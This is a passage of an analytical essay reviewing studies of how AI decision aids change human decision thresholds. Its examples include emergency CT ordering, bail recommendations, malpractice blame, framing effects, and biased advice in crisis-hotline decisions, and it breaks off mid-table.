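A doctor who is unsure about an X-ray can order a CT scan, which is more accurate but exposes the patient to more radiation and takes up time in a busy department. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) found that AI made such scans more necessary. They had expected it to make them less necessary, as many people hope it will.

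In one study, 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments looked at 20 chest X-rays online. Half showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can become fatal if doctors miss it. The doctors first judged whether each X-ray showed one, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure, I would order a CT". They then saw the same X-ray with an AI's result and said whether they would order a CT.

Intended CT orders rose from 8.1% of the answers to 26.7%. They rose from 9.0% to 40.6% for patients with a pneumothorax and from 7.1% to 12.8% for patients without one. Cırıl and colleagues conclude that AI redirected scans towards patients with the condition but did not reduce the number of scans.

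The size of the rise is doubtful because the two questions differed. A doctor who first answered "yes, pneumothorax" counted as not ordering a CT, even if the doctor would have ordered one to confirm the diagnosis. This probably explains much of the change in the obvious cases, where CT orders rose from 2.2% to 30.0% although doctors had already recognised 92.8% of them. About 30% of the answer pairs were also contradictory. When these pairs are excluded, CT orders rose only from 11.5% to 16.7%, and orders for patients without a pneumothorax hardly changed.

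The result for subtle cases is more convincing. Doctors initially answered "no" 339 times for X-rays with a small or hidden pneumothorax, but ordered a CT in 211 of those cases after seeing the AI's mark. They became more willing to scan patients they would otherwise have missed.

The mark may have raised the doctors' perceived risk. Cırıl and colleagues also suggest that doctors treat the mark as a warning about something they must not miss and want a scan to confirm it, which could lower their threshold for ordering one. The survey cannot separate these explanations because the doctors did not report how likely they thought a pneumothorax was.

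The experiment also understates the risk of needless scans. The AI was right about all 20 patients, so no doctor saw a false mark on a healthy lung. The aneurysm study suggests that such marks would raise suspicion, particularly among inexperienced doctors, and some of those doctors would presumably order a scan. Half the patients had a pneumothorax, a far higher share than in an ordinary emergency department. In real use, most patients would not have one, so even a low rate of false marks could lead to many extra scans.

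In the same survey, 80.5% of the doctors agreed that AI could reduce unnecessary chest CTs. That opinion is compatible with their choosing additional scans if they considered all of those scans necessary, but an organisation that asked only for opinions would wrongly expect to do fewer scans.

Earlier decision aids for CT orders had little overall effect. Cırıl and colleagues cite the EmbED study of a tool built into the electronic records of five emergency departments. With the tool, doctors who usually ordered many scans ordered 6–10% fewer, and those who usually ordered few ordered slightly more. If the patients were similar, the first group became more willing to risk missing a finding and the second became more cautious. Both groups moved towards the middle, as one would expect if the tool gave everyone the same threshold.

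But some of that movement could happen without any tool. A doctor who orders unusually many scans in one period may have had unusually sick patients, and will probably order fewer in the next. A trial in Calgary randomly assigned whole groups of doctors to a decision aid or to usual practice. The odds of ordering a CT were 7% lower with the aid, but chance could easily explain that difference, so the trial gives no good evidence of a shift in either direction.

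### Advice from language models

When AI marks a spot on an image, a doctor can check it in seconds, but checking a language model's suggested diagnosis for a whole case can take as much thought as making the diagnosis.

Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, with half of the doctors using GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so doctors would have done much better if they had followed it. Some may have dismissed its correct suggestions (algorithm aversion) or asked it poor questions, but the trial did not measure why using the model did not clearly improve their scores.

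Doctors do follow some bad advice, though. In another randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model about six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious clinical errors into the model's suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course did not fully protect them, and it is unknown whether it helped at all because the trial had no untrained group.

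These results don't show whether doctors became more cautious or bolder, because they measure only the quality of reasoning. A wrong suggestion can lead doctors to miss a disease or to treat one the patient doesn't have, and an overall reasoning score counts both as errors. A trial could settle the question by having the model overstate the danger in some cases and understate it in others, then comparing how many tests and treatments doctors order in each group.

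### From diagnosis to treatment

Few of these studies follow the decision as far as a prescription or an operation. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) comes close, because the diagnosis it tests largely determines whether a child with earache gets antibiotics. In the study, 259 Swedish primary-care doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 pictures of eardrums, each first alone and then with probabilities from an invented AI, which was correct on 18 of the pictures.

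For acute infection, the hit rate rose from 77% to 86% and the false-alarm rate fell from 18% to 16%. Participants mainly became better at recognising an infection (the resulting d' rose from 1.65 to 2.07) and at most slightly readier to diagnose one (c fell from 0.09 to −0.04). Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the pictures a second time, since everyone worked without the AI first.

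On the three pictures that the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, but participants' confidence did not change. Accuracy fell from 35% to 17% among students and from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience, so experience again gave only partial protection.

Hedman and colleagues did not ask who would prescribe antibiotics. A doctor who wrongly diagnoses fewer infections would probably prescribe fewer antibiotics, but might also treat more of the uncertain cases for fear of missing an infection. Researchers can separate these effects by scoring the diagnosis and the plan independently. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* does this in a breast imaging simulation, where a trainee doctor can put a scan in the right category and still choose the wrong next step.

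There is older evidence that wrong advice can affect patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. These patients risked side effects from drugs for a condition they did not have. The clinicians appear more cautious about leaving atrial fibrillation untreated, but they may simply have believed the reading.

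AI can also speed up treatment without changing who receives it. Sánchez reports a trial at four American stroke centres, where software detected blocked arteries in the brain on CT scans and alerted the team through a messaging system. Among 243 treated patients, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner with the software. The trial measured speed, so it doesn't show how sure doctors wanted to be before they operated.

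Doctors might also order more tests after an AI warning to protect themselves from malpractice claims. Sánchez calls this an untested hypothesis. The CT experiment in Turkey cannot test it because the doctors were answering an online survey, with no real patient and no risk of being sued or penalized for ignoring the AI's mark.

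## Shared responsibility and protection from blame

Unlike in the Turkish survey, a doctor in a real emergency department who dismisses an AI's mark may have to defend the decision to an employer or a jury. If the doctor agrees with the AI, they can point out that the software reached the same conclusion. Either prospect could change how much risk the doctor accepts without changing how likely they think the disease is.

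AI decision aids could affect risk appetite through diffusion of responsibility, protection from blame, or both. With diffusion of responsibility, a person feels less responsible for an outcome because a machine shared in the decision. With protection from blame, the actual penalty for an error is smaller if the person followed the machine's recommendation. Either can occur without the other. A loan officer may feel that the software made the decision and still lose the job over a bad loan, while another may feel fully responsible for a bad loan but face no penalty because the software had approved it.

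Onlookers also treat responsibility and punishment differently. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between an adviser and a person who had followed the advice, on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and higher scores put more on the adviser. For selfish advice, human advisers scored 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7. Participants held people slightly more responsible for following an AI than a human, but did not punish them more. The gap in responsibility was so small, though, that a matching gap in punishment would have been hard to detect.

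### How protection moves the threshold

Suppose again that a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, so that the threshold for acting is 10%. These are now the costs to the person who decides, and they include blame. If the aid recommends doing nothing, and following it halves the personal cost of a miss, the threshold becomes

p* = 1 / (1 + 4.5) = 18%.

The person has become bolder about a miss. If the aid recommends acting, and ignoring it doubles the personal cost of a miss, the threshold becomes

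p* = 1 / (1 + 18) = 5%.

Now the person is more cautious about a miss, so blame can push either way, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of bail.

Fear of blame is usually only part of the weight a doctor gives to a miss. If 6 of the 9 units come from concern for the patient and 3 from fear of a lawsuit, halving that fear lowers the total to 7.5 and raises the threshold only to about 12%.

How much risk a person should accept depends on how bad one error is relative to the other. Someone who cares less about both errors, in the same proportion, because a machine shares the decision therefore has no reason to become bolder or more cautious. They have less reason to check the evidence carefully, so a general loss of responsibility should lead to automation bias more than to a change in risk appetite.

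### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The best field evidence on recommendations comes from Kentucky, where judges could learn a defendant's risk level before the state added advice on how to act on it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied more than 130,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

A court officer scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 using 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had another case pending. The officer then phoned a judge, described the case and could mention whether the risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). Judges heard the level but not the score, and decided within minutes whether to demand money for release. Albright calls a decision not to demand money "lenient bail".

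In June 2011 a new state law recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. The scoring stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The legislature was asking judges for a large change. About 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. To match their existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

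Albright first compared the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Lenient bail rose about 16 percentage points more in the first group, a relative increase of about 50% from a starting rate of 31%. The rise was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13. High-risk defendants saw no similar rise, so the judges had not become more lenient with everyone.

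The second comparison used defendants just on either side of the cut-off, who had almost the same risk. After the law took effect, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and because more people in the high group had felony convictions. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the cut-off received lenient bail, this is a relative rise of about 40%.

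The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had ignored it before, part of the rise in both estimates could come from a prediction that was new to them.

To find out how many judges had ignored the label before the law, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Lenient bail was 7.9 percentage points more common on the low-risk side before the law and 9.9 points more common after it. If the label has the same effect on every judge who hears it, judges were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9) before the law.

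At the upper cut-off, the label could account for at most 6.5/0.8 = 8.1 points, so its new use in the remaining 20% of cases adds at most 1.6 points to the effect. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself.

Albright also examined people arrested for minor offences who had a score of zero. Judges hardly needed a risk level to see that these defendants were safe to release, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 points.

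| Defendants | Rise in lenient bail (percentage points) | Rate it is compared with | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at low or moderate risk | about 16 | 31% | about 50% |
| Near the cut-off, before correction | 6.2 | 16% | about 40% |
| Near the cut-off, after correction | 4.6 to 6.2 | 16% | 30–40% |
| Minor offence and a score of zero | about 15 | 66% | 22% |

The 30–40% range is less precise than it looks, because it allows for the unknown effect of the label but not for chance, and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

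Even so, this is the strongest evidence from real decisions that a recommendation can move a threshold. If the judges' beliefs about defendants stayed the same, they began to accept a higher risk of a new crime or a missed court date before requiring money bail, and so became more cautious about jailing someone harmless. The effect was much larger than in Dane County, perhaps because the judge there was already releasing about three-quarters of defendants on a signature bond, which left less for a recommendation to change.

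### Blame or obedience?

Albright's preferred explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In Albright's model, a judge demands money when the risk of misconduct is higher than

(chance that the demand leads to jail) × (cost of jailing) / (cost of misconduct after lenient bail).

Both costs are costs to the judge's reputation. If a recommendation halves the blame for misconduct after lenient bail, the threshold doubles.

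But the data don't measure blame. The threshold would also rise if judges felt they ought to obey a new law, because they would then be more reluctant to demand money from a low-risk defendant. Having to give a reason, however short, also adds a little work to a decision that takes minutes. Judges may also dislike departing from a recommendation once it becomes their reference point. In all these cases, the judges' risk appetite, as measured by their threshold, would have changed for reasons other than fear of blame.

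Another possible explanation is that the judges' beliefs about risk did change. A label such as "moderate" ranks defendants without giving a probability. When the legislature recommended lenient bail for moderate-risk defendants, judges may have concluded that moderate risk was lower than they had thought. This explanation is less plausible for people with no record and a minor charge, who also received lenient bail more often.

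The roughly 150-page law also made other changes. One part directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright removed those offences from the data. But a judge who took the whole law as a call to jail fewer people might have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants for that reason alone.

Albright's support for the blame explanation is anecdotal. Some New York judges told courts that they released people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man committed a lethal crime following his release on low bail that was at odds with his risk assessment. These stories make fear of blame plausible, but the New York judges were describing a legal requirement, which protects them from blame much better than advice does. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright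 concludes only that recommendations seem to change "the cost of certain decisions", which fits the evidence better.

Other research that Albright cites also finds that recommendations change decisions, but it doesn't show that protection from blame is the reason. Hausman found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, although the software's predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines and found that judges' sentences moved with the mistaken recommendations. A stronger test of the blame explanation would be whether judges facing an election follow lenient recommendations more than judges who have just won one.

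### What mock jurors blame doctors for

Researchers can measure blame directly by asking people to judge someone else's decision. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave American adults a story about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

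In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with American adults in 2023 and added German adults and German doctors. German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases, so the doctors' ratings are a better guide to blame in German courts than those of the German adults.

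| The doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| the unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The figure of 6.07 corrects an obvious misprint of 60.07 in the article.

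Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's support. For either dose, that support raised Americans' ratings by 1.22 points in 2020 but by only 0.42 points in 2023. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI, but the wording of the question had also changed slightly. The AI's support clearly raised ratings by German doctors only for the unusual dose, and ratings by German adults only for the standard dose.

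A doctor who has already received the advice must choose between accepting and rejecting it. When the AI recommends the standard dose, accepting is clearly safer because it follows both the AI's advice and normal practice. When the AI recommends the unusual dose, the doctor can follow only one of them. Accepting was slightly safer in the 2020 study, and the later study found accepting and rejecting about equally reasonable in all three groups. A cautious doctor therefore can't avoid blame just by giving standard care.

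The people who gave these ratings had read a single short story and heard no expert witnesses. Tobia and colleagues also point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the treatment is to cause harm. A doctor who is sure that the AI is wrong may be safer ignoring it, because a patient who comes to no harm has little reason to sue.

### Radiologists who disagree with the AI

The threshold formula fits missed findings on scans more closely than it fits doses. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed.

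| What the jurors heard about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| nothing | just over 56% |
| it also missed the bleed | 50% |
| it also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| it found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI made the radiologist look much worse. Making the same mistake as the AI helped the radiologist by only about six points, which could be chance because each group had at most about 270 people. Jurors became much more forgiving once they knew that the AI sometimes missed bleeds. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

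These figures give a rough idea of how far blame could move a threshold. Suppose the whole cost of a miss comes from the chance of losing a lawsuit, and that this cost is 9 when there is no AI. If the AI found the bleed, the cost rises to about 12, and the threshold for calling the scan abnormal falls from 10% to about 8%. If the AI also missed the bleed, the cost falls to about 8 and the threshold rises to 11%, or to about 16% if jurors know the AI's error rate. Radiologists also care about their patients, so the real shifts from blame should be smaller. The earlier example, which doubled or halved the cost of a miss, therefore probably overstates the effect of blame.

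How a radiologist uses the AI can also affect blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by some of the same researchers, in which the AI always flagged the scan correctly and the radiologist always missed the bleed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 mock jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI.

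When the radiologist read the scan twice, blame fell to about the level found in the earlier experiment when no AI was used. The radiologist still wrongly disagreed with the AI, but had evidently formed an independent opinion. A hospital could therefore reduce the pressure to agree with the AI by changing the order of work, although a second reading takes time.

Grayson Baird, a co-author, argues in Penn State's account that radiologists have strong reasons not to contradict AI, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result. This would mean that radiologists order follow-up tests at a lower threshold, but the experiments measured how jurors assign blame and did not examine radiologists' decisions about ordering tests.

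### Whether doctors expect to be blamed

Blame can change a decision only if the person making it expects to be blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI, for example when a tool flags a patient as suicidal but the psychiatrist's assessment suggests otherwise. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

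Not all of these doctors expected protection if they followed the AI. One psychiatrist thought that a colleague who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Doctors with that view would expect to be penalized if they ignored a warning but not protected if they accepted an all-clear. Their threshold for acting would then fall after a warning and stay the same after an all-clear, so on average they would become more cautious about missing a suicidal patient.

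Worry about liability may fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of a tool for sorting chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, found that liability was radiologists' main ethical and legal concern before the tool arrived. Some were at first wary of disagreeing with it, but they soon became comfortable overriding it and came to think that liability would be no more of a problem than before. A study of the first few weeks with a new aid could therefore overstate how much fear of blame affects decisions. These findings come from interviews, which may not reflect how often radiologists override the tool.

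### Blame for drone strikes

In war, protection from blame could make an operator more willing to risk killing civilians. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public. The more autonomy the machine had, the less respondents blamed the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians. Respondents' trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

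If killing civilians by mistake becomes half as bad for the operator personally and a miss stays as bad as before, a threshold of 10% for striking falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 9), or about 5%, so the operator would attack on weaker evidence.

This goes well beyond what the surveys measured. They varied how much the machine did on its own, and it is reasonable to blame operators less when they have less control. An operator who receives advice and then decides to fire keeps full control, so the public might blame that operator as much as one who had no advice. Commanders and military courts, whose opinions matter more to an operator's career, may also judge differently from the public.

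### Feeling less responsible

Before today's AI, Cummings warned designers in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems could weaken users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability, particularly in the military. Experiments since then have given a more complicated picture.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people may even feel more responsible when working with an AI than with a human colleague. In its first study, participants imagined assessing loan applications with one or the other, then rated their own responsibility for a bad outcome from 0 to 100. One possible reason for the effect is that a colleague can share the blame, whereas many people may doubt that software can be responsible for anything. But the study compared two kinds of partner, so people working with an AI could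 still feel less responsible than they would alone.

Feelings of responsibility also depend on how much a person contributes to a decision. In an experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), participants were poor at a detection task and had help from a classification system that was much better at it. Some received a system with a threshold like their own, and others received one with a very different threshold. The second group relied much less on the system, contributed more to the final decisions, and felt more responsible for them.

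When the system's threshold differed from theirs, participants kept more of the decision for themselves and felt more responsible as a result. This matters for risk appetite because it reverses the usual order of cause and effect, in which sharing responsibility with a system leads people to adopt its tolerance for errors. Keeping control had a drawback, since the system was far better at detection than the participants were.

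The closest link between felt responsibility and behaviour comes from the flight simulator study. Skitka asked participants who had an aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the tasks. Among 39 participants, agreement correlated at 0.44 with failing to respond when the aid was silent and at 0.66, a strong relationship for a questionnaire, with following its wrong instructions.

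The correlations don't show that the feeling caused the errors. Participants answered after the task, when those who had followed the aid throughout could accurately report that it had taken over. The belief that the aid made them more accurate had almost the same correlations with the two errors, 0.44 and 0.59, so both answers may only reflect how much participants had relied on the aid. In Skitka's later experiment, sharing the task with another person didn't increase errors, as diffusion of responsibility might predict it would, although the second person's checking could have made up for any loss of effort.

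### Making people accountable

If a loss of responsibility causes errors, making people answer for their decisions should prevent some of those errors. Mosier and colleagues tested this with pilots used to computerised cockpits and found that accountability imposed by the researchers made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

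In a later, more encouraging experiment, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Professional pilots may already feel accountable for a flight, so an experimenter telling them they are accountable might have little effect.

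Accountability of this kind makes people look at the evidence, so it first affects perceived risk. It could also change the threshold if the person expects more punishment for one kind of error than for the other. A hospital that investigates every missed cancer but never a needless biopsy would make its doctors more cautious about missing cancer, with or without an AI.

No study seems to have shown directly that people take greater risks because a machine makes them feel less responsible. Skitka measured how responsible people felt, but looked at errors rather than accepted risks. Albright found a change in the risk judges accepted, but could not observe what they felt. The study of random lottery recommendations comes closer, though the few participants who followed them may have done so for reasons other than feeling less responsible. A direct test would give people known odds, make someone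 else bear the losses, and vary whether the machine appears to share the decision.

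## Framing: how the same prediction is presented

The wording of an aid's advice may affect a decision even when nobody will be blamed. Software can report either that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and anyone who reads one figure can work out the other.

Framing, strictly defined, occurs when two presentations of the same information lead to different decisions. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes the two versions as "logically equivalent". Many changes in presentation don't meet this definition because one version contains more information. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, one group learned how often an AI was wrong, another learned how often it was right, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. A difference between the first two groups would be a framing effect, but a difference between either of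 them and the third could come from the extra information.

Readers can't always recover the absolute risk from a prediction stated relative to a reference. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with machine predictions of mortality. Absolute predictions improved the clinicians' own forecasts more than relative predictions alone did, but the better forecasts did not change key decisions about palliative care or end-of-life planning.

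Two equivalent sentences can still suggest different things. If a surgeon describes a risk in terms of deaths rather than survival, a patient may reasonably wonder why. This is one reason to doubt that rational people must always treat equivalent statements alike, and *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* also rejects that as a general rule. The wording should suggest less when software prints the same sentence for every patient, because it then reveals nothing about the individual patient.

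### Gains and losses

In the classic medical experiment, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked three groups of people, including patients and doctors, to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. *Flipping Patients and Frames* explains that surgery offered a better outlook over five years but a slightly larger immediate risk. All three groups found surgery much more attractive when they read about the probability of living instead of the probability of dying. According to *Puzzle*, a short retelling of the study, 84% of physicians chose surgery when told that 90% of patients survive the first month, compared with 50% when told that 10% die in the first month.

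More people also chose surgery when the treatments were named, and when they saw life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities. A treatment's name and a life expectancy both add information, so these two results are not framing in the strict sense.

The best-known explanation is prospect theory, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each additional gain or loss counts for less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

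Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, illustrated the effect of framing with a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, most people chose the gamble.

A simple version of the theory reproduces this. Suppose the felt size of an outcome grows with its square root:

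- In lives saved, the certain option is worth √200 = 14.1 and the gamble ⅓ × √600 = 8.2, so the certain option is better.
- In deaths, the certain option is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble −⅔ × √600 = −16.3, so the gamble is better.

Loss wording made people more willing to risk the worst outcome in the disease problem, but less willing to risk an immediate death in the surgery problem. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) calls the surgery result a "reverse pattern". The same square-root rule can explain it. If nobody dies in the first month of radiation, the number of survivors per hundred patients is 90 with surgery and 100 with radiation, a felt difference of 0.5. The number of deaths is 10 with surgery and none with radiation, a felt difference of 3.2 even before losses receive extra weight. Loss wording can therefore reduce risk appetite when it highlights one option's danger, and increase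 it when every option is described as a loss.

Other explanations don't rely on a value curve. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* describes one in which people compare the sentences themselves. Only the gamble mentions that some people might not be saved, in the version about lives saved, or that some might not die, in the version about deaths. The example itself also has a problem, because the two versions don't give the same information to a reader who takes "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200".

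Neither experiment shows whether wording changes risk appetite. People may choose differently because "10% die" sounds riskier than "90% survive", not because they will accept a different amount of risk.

### Frames from an algorithm

In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) tested whether the wording of an AI's prediction affects hiring. 750 people recruited online decided which job candidates to interview. They saw each candidate's grades and experience, along with an AI's estimate of the probability of success, the probability of failure, or both. The wording made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the AI.

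However, agreement is a poor measure of caution. The study counted recruiters as agreeing with the AI when they invited a candidate with a predicted chance of success of at least 50%, or rejected one with a lower chance. If the failure wording made recruiters ten percentage points less likely to invite strong and weak candidates alike, they would agree with the AI less often about the strong ones and more often about the weak ones. With equal numbers of each, total agreement would stay the same. Another weakness is that fewer than half the participants passed both attention checks.

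Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the other details about each candidate drew attention away from the wording. Two earlier studies that the paper cites also show little sign of a strong framing effect. In one, presenting a task as a chance to gain a client or as a chance to lose one did not change how much people relied on a decision aid. In the other, the framing of an automated report affected Mexican participants' intention to investigate fraud but not American participants'.

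The user of a language model may supply the frame. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Each question gave either the chance of success or the matching chance of not succeeding, and the model answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

The wording changed the answer in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons, or 32%. Only 42 of these changes were between "yes" and "no". In 1,301 comparisons the answer went from "uncertain" with gain wording to "no" with loss wording, and in another 681 from "yes" to "uncertain". The models therefore mostly became more cautious about the proposed action when the question mentioned failure. The share of changed answers ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33%. Random variation between answers was not enough to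 explain the effect.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite shift. With no further information available, all six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The two studies are compatible if they differ in the same way as the surgery and disease problems. Zhang and colleagues' questions highlighted the danger of one action, whereas the six models chose between a safe option and a riskier one.

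Extra information usually weakened the framing effect, as Sánchez Olszewski suggested it might for people. When the models could consult four cards with more information, the gap fell to 10 points or less in four models and from 79 to 32 points in a fifth, but it grew from 60 to 66 points in GPT-4o-mini.

Two users with the same odds may get different advice, "uncertain" for one and "no" for the other, rather than the same advice framed differently. When Zhang and colleagues put the probability into a standard form, the share of changed answers fell from 34% to 7% in a repeated test. They did not test whether users would have acted on the difference.

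### A flag or an instruction

An aid can describe a danger or tell the user how to respond. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. Calling the police on a harmless patient could put him at risk from them, while failing to call them about a violent one could endanger the medical team.

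The summaries randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American, and whether they identified him as Muslim. One group decided without AI. The other four received advice from a language model that was either unbiased or deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice came either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag for risk of violence, which appeared when, and only when, the model would have recommended calling the police.

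The table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the AI suggested it. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Participants | Instruction, unbiased AI | Instruction, biased AI | Flag, unbiased AI | Flag, biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

If 30% of clinicians would otherwise call the police in a given case, an odds ratio of 2.82 would raise that share to about 55%. An odds ratio of 0.87 would lower it to about 27%, a change that chance could easily explain.

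Without AI, participants showed no clear bias. With instructions from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. The corresponding figures for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72. With biased flags, neither group showed a clear difference by race or religion.

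The evidence is strong that people followed the biased model's instructions more than its flags, but weaker that flags reduced racial bias. Among clinicians, the odds ratio for African-American men was 1.54 with instructions and 1.12 with flags, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. Adam and colleagues also note that stating race and religion outright may have made participants more alert to their own prejudices. Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment.

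Flags also have a drawback, because non-experts did not clearly respond to them even when the model was unbiased. Weaker advice protects people from a bad model partly by making them less responsive to any model. The command displays for icing had the opposite problem, because they did more harm than status displays when they were wrong.

This comparison is close to strict framing, because the flag and the instruction came from the same output and participants already knew that a risk of violence was the reason to call the police. But a missing flag is easier to overlook than an instruction to send medical help, and an instruction may sound more certain than a flag for "risk". Participants did not report how dangerous they thought each man was, so the instruction could have changed the risk they perceived, their threshold for calling the police, or both.

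### The recommendation as a default

The model by McLaughlin and Spiess, introduced earlier with the bail example, may explain why an instruction could change the threshold. In the model, the person treats the recommendation as a default and considers an error worse if it came from deviating from that default. The person and the algorithm also each have information the other lacks.

Fear of blame, for example after an audit, is one reason for the extra cost. The penalties are often unequal because a needless test rarely leads to a lawsuit.

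Loss aversion may also make a doctor's decision depend on the recommendation. The doctor may compare the outcome with what would have happened under the recommendation, and give more weight to any shortfall. If losses count double, so does every error made against the advice. With the usual weights of 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the 10% threshold then falls to about 5% after a recommendation to test and rises to about 18% after a recommendation not to test, as in the earlier example of blame.

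Suppose an aid estimates a 12% risk of disease for each of 100 patients and recommends testing all of them. The doctor then examines them and finds that 50 have a 6% risk and 50 have an 18% risk. The expected losses to the patients, excluding any to the doctor, are as follows.

| Risk after examination | Patients | Cost of testing all | Cost of testing none |
|---|---|---|---|
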